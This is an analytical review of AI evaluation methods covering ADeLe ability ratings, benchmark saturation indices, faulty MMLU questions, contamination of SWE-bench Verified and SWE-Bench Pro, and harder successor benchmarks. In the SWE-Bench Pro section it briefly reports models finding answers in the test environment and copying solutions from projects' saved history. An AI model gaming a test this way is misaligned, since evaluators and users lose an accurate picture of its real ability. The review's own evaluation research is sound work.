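Each ability has a rubric, a written guide that defines levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities and five cover knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover what makes a question harder without requiring a particular skill. Volume is the time a competent person would need. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, which matters because a model may have memorized a familiar one.

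Zhou and colleagues want a level to mean the same thing for every ability. Roughly one person in $10^{\,l-1}$ should be able to answer a question at level $l$, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. For the knowledge rubrics, they based this spacing on education statistics, and they extended it to the other rubrics as a rule of thumb.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did the rating. For each rubric, it read the levels and the question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number. One of the questions concerns a 58-year-old man, and its ratings were:

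| Level | Demands that GPT-4o placed at this level |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
| 0 | Forming new concepts, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

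The question mainly demands knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine. A nineteenth number, assigned without a rubric, measures how hard the answer is to guess. It is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions per rubric and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. On that scale, GPT-4o gave a 4 to a question about the results of fertilisation that people had rated 0.

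The ratings don't depend much on using GPT-4o. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report an agreement of 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But all these checks compare language models' ratings with those of a few of the method's own developers, who might share a mistaken reading of a rubric.

### From a model's answers to its abilities

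Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. To measure Llama's knowledge of natural sciences, they kept only the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was rated higher than natural sciences. This excluded the question about the 58-year-old man, which is rated 4 for natural sciences and 5 for applied sciences.

They then calculated the share of correct answers at each level and fitted the same kind of logistic curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the level of demand in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The model's ability is again the level at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B. With a slope of 1, a model with this ability would get about 79% of level-3 questions and 33% of level-5 questions right. Repeating the procedure for the other 17 demands completes the model's profile.

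An ability score depends less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the 3,785 questions right. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower its average to below 40%, but wouldn't change its success rate at any level or its ability score of 4.3.

The score still depends partly on the questions. A question rated 4 for both natural sciences and logical reasoning counts towards both curves. If most level-4 science questions also need difficult logic, a model that is bad at logic will appear to know less science than it does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their way of selecting questions makes the curves depend on which demands tend to occur together.

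The ability profiles of the 15 models differ in ways an average score would hide. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, did particularly well on logical and quantitative reasoning. The reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, but that result is based on only about 300 questions.

### What "reasoning" benchmarks demand

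The ratings also show whether a benchmark measures what its builders say it does. Zhou and colleagues look for questions that demand a wide range of levels of the intended ability and little of any other. The logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination fall short because they also demand a good deal of most other abilities. In several benchmarks of reasoning about time, the problem is that the questions all demand about the same level.

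In an essay promoting the method, the ADeLe Team gives 14 benchmarks a validity score, which appears to be the overlap between the abilities a benchmark claims to measure and those it does measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The LSAT may still require reasoning, because a benchmark can fail when its questions all demand a similar amount of an ability. An examiner may want such questions when deciding who meets a fixed standard.

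The ratings help explain why one model can seem both good and bad at reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored close to 100% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. The reasoning ratings are low for GSM8K, mostly around 3 for the easy half of OlymMATH, and mostly around 4 for the hard half. All three scores are compatible with a model that can reason up to a certain level.

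A harder test doesn't always demand more reasoning. The questions in GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of the science test GPQA, mostly demand more knowledge, and their reasoning ratings are slightly lower. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper in which models failed as puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi grew larger. Adding discs makes the solution longer, but according to the ratings, most of the added difficulty comes from volume and little from reasoning. This result depends on the definition of reasoning already written into the rubrics, since another definition could include keeping track of a long solution.

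### Predicting answers to new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance of a right answer from a question's 19 numbers. They compared it with two programs that work from the question's text: Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for the purpose, and a random forest that used GloVe, an older method of representing words as numbers.

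The table shows how often each program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

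These are averages that give more weight to models with higher accuracy. The ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they held up better on new ones. Their probabilities were also more realistic, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the 0.88 listed for GPT-4o in the table, but the table's measure is not the share of predictions that were correct. The 0.88 also comes from familiar tasks; on new benchmarks, the value was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1.

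A single difficulty rating came fairly close to the full set of ability ratings on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and this rating scored 0.70, against 0.75 for the full set. It did slightly better than the full set for two of the four DeepSeek models. General difficulty therefore accounts for about four fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing, as one would expect if a general factor explains most benchmark results. The full set helped more on familiar tasks, where it scored 0.84 and the difficulty rating scored 0.73.

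The predictions also don't show that the ability profiles are accurate, because the random forest doesn't use the profiles. It learns directly from the model's right and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that subtracts each demand from the corresponding ability, turns the differences into probabilities and averages them. The best version scored 0.76 on the full set of questions, compared with 0.84 for the random forest on familiar tasks. Comparing a profile with a task by eye is closer to using the formula than to using the random forest.

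Zhou and colleagues' choice of questions may have made prediction easier. They started with 21,996 and removed more than a quarter, mostly because GPT-4o judged the question or its official answer to be faulty, or because two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Removing bad questions is sensible, but some of the requests users make will still be unclear. Removing the questions the graders disagreed about might also help explain why GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. GPT-4o also rated the questions, but that is a less likely reason, since it was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 rated them.

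### Can the scales saturate?

An ability score can keep rising, unlike a percentage, which stops at 100. If researchers add questions at levels 7 and 8, older models will presumably fail nearly all of them, so their scores should barely change. Scores from different years would then stay comparable, which isn't true of an index that replaces its tests.

But the test can still have too few hard questions. The curve for understanding other minds rests on only 13 questions at level 5, and the one for identifying relevant information on 23. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the whole set right, and the best models still did well at level 5 on several abilities. On those abilities, their curves had not fallen to 50% at the highest level tested, so the method had to estimate where they would.

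That estimate depends partly on an artificial point that Zhou and colleagues add at level 20 when fitting each curve. They assume that success there is zero and give the point half of the total weight. This makes little difference for a model that already fails most level-5 questions, but for a stronger model it helps determine where the curve crosses 50%, and so the ability score. An ability score of 7 therefore depends partly on assumed results for questions that nobody has written.

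Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of very hard questions. They suggest a second rubric for questions that reach level 5, with levels from 5 to 10 and above. By their rule of thumb, about one person in a billion, or eight people alive today, could answer a question at level 10. Writing such questions, checking the answers and telling level 9 from level 10 would be difficult for people and for any rating model.

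The need is already pressing, because all 15 models predate the March 2025 preprint. The published results don't show how well the current scales would separate GPT-6.2 Astra from Claude Fable 5.2.

### Abilities defined in advance

The ADeLe Team objects to factor analysis because it uses only the differences between models, and so misses any ability that they all have or all lack. Psychologists can accept this because the structure of human abilities changes slowly, but new AI models arrive every few months. One study found three factors and a later one found a single general factor, which the team attributes to changing sets of models and narrow sets of tests.

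The team argues that Epoch AI's common scale has the same problem, since adding new models and benchmarks can change the scores of old ones. ADeLe instead calculates a model's abilities from that model's answers alone. These abilities are also defined in advance, whereas someone has to interpret and name each statistical factor. EvalTree, which groups questions by skill, also produces readable names, but its groups differ between benchmarks.

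This is a good argument for fixed scales, but it doesn't show that these 18 are the right ones. Abilities with separate names may not be separate in a language model. Ratings for forming new concepts correlated above 0.8 with ratings for two other demands. On new benchmarks, a random forest using only six of the 19 numbers scored 0.74, almost the same as with all of them. Zhou and colleagues reply that the most useful demands vary between families of models, so dropping the others could make predictions worse elsewhere.

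The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers check how well it predicts results, but its own comparisons suggest the choice can matter a good deal. Ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a list of learning goals that teachers use, scored only 0.58 on new benchmarks. However, Bloom's taxonomy was a weak competitor because it doesn't describe separate abilities.

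The levels are open to question too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne test might be at level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children can do this by about age five, yet by the rule of thumb only one person in a thousand should pass a level-4 question. They also want level 6 to mean twice the demand of level 3, but it is hard to see what "twice" means when each step up a level is supposed to cut the number of people who succeed to a tenth.

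Later work has started to revise the levels. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) keeps the rubrics but estimates what share $p$ of the world's population would answer a question correctly, and sets its level at

$$L = -\log_B p$$

where $B$ is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2. The estimates allow for differences in schooling, age, language and other factors, which matters because the people who take tests are rarely typical of humanity. But a language model makes these adjustments as well, so they also need checking against real people's answers.

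Other researchers are extending the approach to measure what models tend to do, as well as what they can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe rubrics in measuring these tendencies, known as propensities. A co-author of the original paper argues in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that this could help with safety testing, but warns of a likely bias in the method's favour. Both projects build on the rubrics, which is not the same as independently repeating the original predictions on current models.

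## Why benchmarks stop telling the best models apart

The ADeLe question set has few questions at its highest levels, and the best models already get many of them right. If those answers reflect real ability, the models have mastered that part of the test. But top scores on a benchmark can also bunch together for other reasons. Models may have seen the questions in training or practised for that particular test. Faulty questions may put a perfect score out of reach, or the test may have too few questions to show small differences between models.

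Suppose the best model on a benchmark scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 88%. Each of these invented cases could produce those scores:

| Cause | What could lie behind 92% and 88% | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | True accuracies of 80% and 70%, with 60% of the questions memorised by both models | Test the models on new questions of the same kind |
| Faulty questions | True accuracies of 100% and about 96%, with 8% of the official answers wrong | Have experts recheck the questions |
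| Too few questions | A true accuracy of 90% for both models, separated by luck on 100 questions | Use a larger test |

In the contamination case, a real difference of ten points shrinks to four, because both models get the memorised questions right whatever their ability. When both models have instead mastered the skill, they usually score close to 100% and do about as well on other tests of it.

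### Akhtar and colleagues' sixty benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how often top scores bunch together. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept only text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring rules and a leaderboard with recent results for several models. They then added two benchmarks from a search of highly cited papers and searched further to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. The final 60 benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its size, its format and who wrote the questions.

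These rules favour benchmarks that developers still use. A test that everyone has abandoned, perhaps because models had solved it, is unlikely to have a current leaderboard. BIG-bench was excluded because it didn't have one. Akhtar and colleagues still name it as an example of how breadth can help a benchmark resist saturation, but their data can't support that claim.

They call a benchmark stagnated, rather than saturated, if its top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically but are not near the highest score that seems attainable.

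Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the error expected in that gap. Write $s_1$ and $s_5$ for the two scores as fractions, and $n$ for the number of questions. Then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index $S$ is 1 if the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high if $S$ is at least 0.9, high if it is at least 0.7, moderate if it is at least 0.3, low if it is at least 0.01, and very low otherwise.

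If two models score 92% and 88% on a test with 10,000 questions, the standard error is 4.2 points. The 4-point gap is then 0.94 standard errors and the index is 0.41, which is moderate. If the test has only 400 questions, the standard error rises to 9.5 points and the index to 0.84, which is high.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

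### A generous allowance for error

The usual formula for sampling error divides by $n$, but the index divides by the square root of $n$, so it gives a test of 10,000 questions the sampling error of a test with 100. By the usual formula, the four-point gap on 10,000 questions is more than nine standard errors, so the first model is clearly better than the fifth on that kind of question. The index still classifies the benchmark as moderately saturated.

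Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have almost no measured error. Some extra allowance is sensible because differences in prompts, grading and settings also affect scores, and their effect doesn't shrink as a test gets longer. But the study doesn't measure those differences, so it can't show that the square root is the right allowance.

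The choice matters a great deal for individual benchmarks. The table uses the five cases Akhtar and colleagues work through, and the last column gives the index recalculated with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
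| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category when the full size is used. Akhtar and colleagues reply that most of the others move only to a neighbouring category and that the order of the benchmarks hardly changes (rank correlation 0.92). The order is also the same in these five cases, but three of them move by two or more categories. Using the full size can only lower the index, so it can only reduce the count of 29.

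Using the full test size in the index can understate saturation. If five equally good models took a test and their errors were independent, luck alone would put the highest score about 1.6 standard errors above the lowest on average. At that gap the index is 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the test can't separate the models. On Math-500, the gap is 1.4 standard errors by the usual formula, less than luck would typically produce, yet its saturation still counts as low on the full-size index.

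The categories also fit poorly with the study's own test of whether two models differ, which requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, equivalent to an index of about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues say Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, still separates models well, but by their formula its gap is only 1.23 standard errors. The index is therefore more useful for comparing how close the top models' scores are on each benchmark than for counting saturated benchmarks.

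The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues take the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top model is always at it. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but LiveBench still counts towards the 29.

Akhtar and colleagues list BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, without giving its scores. That classification is doubtful, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 93.1% in June 2024, leaving less than seven points for later models to gain. Developers may have stopped reporting results on the benchmark, which could explain the classification. A leaderboard with one strong model and four older ones would show a wide gap even if the test had become easy for current models. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards omit new models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026)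 also stress in *EvalSafetyGap* that saturation depends on which models are compared and how they are tested.

### Six hypotheses about what causes saturation

Akhtar and colleagues tested six ideas about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | More saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
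| Tests written partly or wholly by machines | Grouped by how they were made | Not supported: fully synthetic tests had low saturation, but were recent |
| Tests with a fixed set of answers | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | All 60 | Weak trend with age, no clear link with use |
| Tests built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

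Among the ways benchmarks were made, the clearest difference in saturation was between those built by experts and those built by crowdworkers. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age.

The result for private tests is very weak evidence because there were only four of them. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

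The trend with age is also modest and was not statistically significant on its own. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. With about 20 benchmarks in each group, the standard error of the difference would be around 15 points, larger than the difference itself. More frequently cited benchmarks were also more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after adjusting for age.

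When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and test size predicted the index most consistently. The result for size is partly due to the index's formula, which gives a lower value when there are more questions, even if the scores stay the same. The analysis explained 88% of the variation in the index. But it used nine kinds of property, and interactions between some of them, to explain only 60 benchmarks, so it might predict the index much less well for new benchmarks.

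Two thirds of the benchmarks had documented problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, and these benchmarks were more saturated than the rest. They were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9. Flaws might cause saturation, or researchers might have had longer to find flaws in the older benchmarks. Finding out which explanation is right requires examining individual benchmarks.

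### Mastery and tests without a single right answer

The best models may well have mastered Math-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues used, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%, a difference of five questions. Models have since done well on much harder mathematics. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Math-500 is also known to be contaminated, so the models may have seen the questions in training as well as learned how to solve them.

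In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the saturation index to four types of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had top scores close to 100%. Most writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but their top scores were well below the maximum.

Majumdar argues that some tasks have a ceiling that no model can exceed, because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The ceiling is

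$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the right output before reading the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. A fully specified arithmetic problem has a ceiling of 1. The ceiling is lower for a factual question that leaves out a necessary detail, but supplying the detail would raise it. For a poem, part of the uncertainty comes from readers' tastes, and no prompt can remove that part.

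This may explain why scores on writing tests level off early, but the benchmark results aren't conclusive. Scores could also level off because the grader is strict or inconsistent, or because the models still write badly.

### Wrong answers in MMLU

Even on a test with right answers, faulty questions can limit how high a model scores. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

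Some questions are unclear or have badly separated answer options. Others have no correct option, several correct options or the wrong official answer. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In a formal logic question, one formula is marked correct and another that means the same thing is marked wrong.

Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions, and about a third of the questions had the wrong official answer. The experts' judgements aren't perfect either. In the five subjects where three of them checked the same questions, their agreement ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

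If 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty, a model that knows every subject perfectly is guaranteed a score of only about 93.5%. If it matches the official answer on a quarter of the faulty questions, it scores about 95%. Anthropic lists scores between 91.1% and 93.6% for leading models on MMMLU, a version of MMLU in 14 other languages. If the translations kept the original faults, faulty questions may account for many of the models' remaining errors.

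Faulty questions can also reveal memorisation. A model that hasn't seen the test should do much worse on questions with wrong official answers. But in professional law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions, and Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised them. Many of the faulty law questions, though, are faulty only because they don't say that they concern US law. A model can guess that, so it could answer some of them correctly without having memorised them.

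Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rank after removing the faulty questions, but these are less impressive than they look. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first, but the earlier rank is from a long public leaderboard and the later one is among only ten models. Only 43 virology questions remained, and all ten models scored within three questions of one another, with Llama and three others tied for first.

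In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions can't explain the drop, since more than three quarters of the questions would have to be faulty. Something else about how the model was tested must have changed.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both faulty questions and contamination. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works without breaking anything else. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version to filter out bad ones.

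OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark 18 months after releasing it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to limits in the models or flaws in the tasks. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task.

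They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report. Another 5.1% had other problems.

About 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The number of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500.

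Some models did have information that the tasks didn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had already learned about the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact task details for some tasks. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may not use it when solving the task.

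Two months later, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, ten points above the apparent ceiling. Even if all its failures were on the faulty tasks, it must have passed at least 51 of them. Some of these tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, since a capable model can sometimes guess what a test requires from the surrounding code. The model may also have remembered the answers.

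Anthropic checked for memorisation by having a Claude model compare every attempted fix with the original and estimate how likely the tested model was to have copied it. Removing every task above a chosen likelihood threshold cut 8% to 15% of the tasks from each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points, leaving it at least 9.6 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview also did better on Anthropic's private coding tests.

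This is good evidence that memorisation doesn't explain most of the improvement, but weaker evidence that the 93.9% score is accurate. A model could remember only the name of a required function and write the rest itself, which a check for copied code might miss. Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect and that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

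A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark with so many broken tasks partly because some faults raise scores. If a task's tests check too little of what the task asks for, an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI's human reviewers found this problem in 9.4% of the tasks. Some models also found answers in the test environment. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' saved history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

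Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should be trusted without an audit trail that includes the results of audits and checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. The second score would make it easier to tell whether models had stopped improving or had already solved all the sound questions.

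### How much contamination raises scores

Test questions can reach a model's training data in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists files copied from a benchmark's own website, blog posts that discuss the questions, practice sets that resemble the test, and deliberate training on the test to raise the score. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases and translations.

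Contamination is common in multilingual tests too. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects earlier findings on ten open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Seven showed signs of having been trained on XNLI and nine on XQuAD, both of which are part of XTREME.

Such findings don't show how much the scores rose, but researchers can estimate this by removing or changing the suspect questions. *IronLLM* (2026) reports the results of removing them for a small model for robots and other devices. On most benchmarks, the model's score changed by no more than 2.5 points, and on several it rose slightly. The developers were checking their own model, and they could remove only the overlaps they had detected.

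CharXiv Reasoning tests how well models read scientific charts. Most of its questions and answers were in Claude's training data. Anthropic rewrote 100 of the questions so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals.

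So most of a test can appear in a model's training data without raising its score much. But the rewritten questions may have been slightly easier, and 100 questions are too few to rule out an effect of a few points. Few questions in MMMU-Pro, a test that combines pictures and text, were easy to rewrite, so Anthropic could not make a similar comparison and left that benchmark out of its report.

A test that finds no contamination is also hard to trust. According to a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), no method of detecting contamination works reliably in all settings. The paper is sceptical of AI in general, but it accepts that not all high scores are contaminated. It concludes from the review that contamination can rarely be ruled out.

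Even a small effect from contamination matters when the top models have similar scores. If contamination adds 2.5 points to one model's score and nothing to another's, it can reverse a two-point lead. If it helps all models equally, it can hide a real difference, as in the invented example at the start. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful information in an old, leaked test comes from the few questions that are still hard and that models haven't seen.

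### Too few questions

A test can be sound and uncontaminated and still be too short. The science test GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. In April 2026 Anthropic listed these scores:

| Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% |

The first and last of these models differ by about six questions. If their errors are independent, that gap is only 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. Averaging five attempts, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, reduces the random variation in a model's answers but not the variation that comes from which questions are on the test.

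Confirming a gap of that size would take roughly 500 questions. Confirming the 0.2-point gap between Mythos Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro would take about 100,000, or fewer if the models tend to miss the same questions. The two models may well differ in ways that matter to a scientist, but their total scores on 198 questions can't show those differences.

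## Whether harder, hidden or refreshed tests last longer

A longer version of GPQA Diamond would separate today's best models more reliably, but stronger models would soon answer the extra questions too. Benchmark builders have mostly tried writing harder questions, keeping the questions secret or replacing them regularly. Harder questions help when models have mastered the old ones, and the other two remedies address the problem of models having seen the questions in training.

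Bowman and Dahl offer a yardstick for judging these remedies. They want a benchmark to meet four criteria:

1. A model that does well on it should be good at the task itself, across the full range of language the task involves.
2. Its official answers should be correct and unambiguous.
3. It should be large enough or hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. It should reveal harmful social biases and give developers no reason to build biased models.

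"What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that a benchmark should be valid, have reliably labelled answers, have enough statistical power to detect differences between models, and discourage harmful social biases. Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria at the time. Making a test harder helps with statistical power, but it can make the test less valid and its labels less reliable.

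### Three harder successors

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and more than a year later the leading models were still within about a point of that score. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a successor, *MMLU-Pro*. To remove easy questions, they gave MMLU to eight small open models and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models got right. They then added science and engineering problems from a website and two research datasets, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, so most questions have ten options instead of four. Experts checked the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro then looked for "wrong" options that might be right, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged. This review found 1,953 such options in the questions from MMLU alone. The finished test has 12,032 questions.

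*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced BIG-Bench Hard after top models had scored above 90% on it and developers had stopped reporting it. The old test had shortcuts. For example, in a task about naming a shape from drawing commands, three line commands always meant a triangle. The new test replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that needs similar skills. In one old task, the model had to know the normal order of English adjectives. In the new version, it has to work out the adjective order of an invented variety of English from examples.

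Kazemi and colleagues tried each draft task on two Google models and made it harder until both scored below 70%. To do this, they sometimes had to study how a model solved the task. Lengthening true-or-false expressions such as "(not True) or False" didn't make them harder for one model, because it wrote a line of Python code to evaluate them. The team therefore replaced some of the terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa".

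*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries, who competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes. A question went to human review only if several leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and two rounds of review reduced these to 2,500 public questions and a private set.

| Test | Released | Best score at release | Later record |
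|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6% (GPT-4o) | Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index in January 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% (o3-mini, text questions only) | About 38% in February 2026 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | February 2025 | 44.8% (o3-mini) | – |

MMLU-Pro separated strong models well at first. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by nine points on it, compared with one point on MMLU. MMLU-Pro has ten answer options per question instead of four, which makes lucky guesses rarer, but this explains little of the wider gap. If models guess blindly when they don't know the answer, a one-point gap with four options becomes only 1.2 points with ten. Most of the difference must come from harder questions, or from wrong options that mislead a model with partial knowledge. Even so, the test stayed in the Artificial Analysis index for only 19 months after its release.

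The 44.8% that o3-mini scored on BIG-Bench Extra Hard makes the test look further from saturation than it was. That score is a harmonic mean, which Kazemi and colleagues use to reward models that are good at everything. A plain average over questions gives o3-mini 54.2%, and the model already scored above 70% on five of the 23 tasks.

A harmonic mean can also rise suddenly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 35% across the tasks, but its official score was 6.8% because it scored zero on two of them. Kazemi and colleagues add one point to every task score to avoid dividing by zero. With that adjustment, a model with two zeros can score at most about 10%, even with full marks on the other 21 tasks. Raising DeepSeek-R1's two zeros to 20% would lift its official score to about 16%. A low first score on this scale is therefore a poor predictor of how long the test will last.

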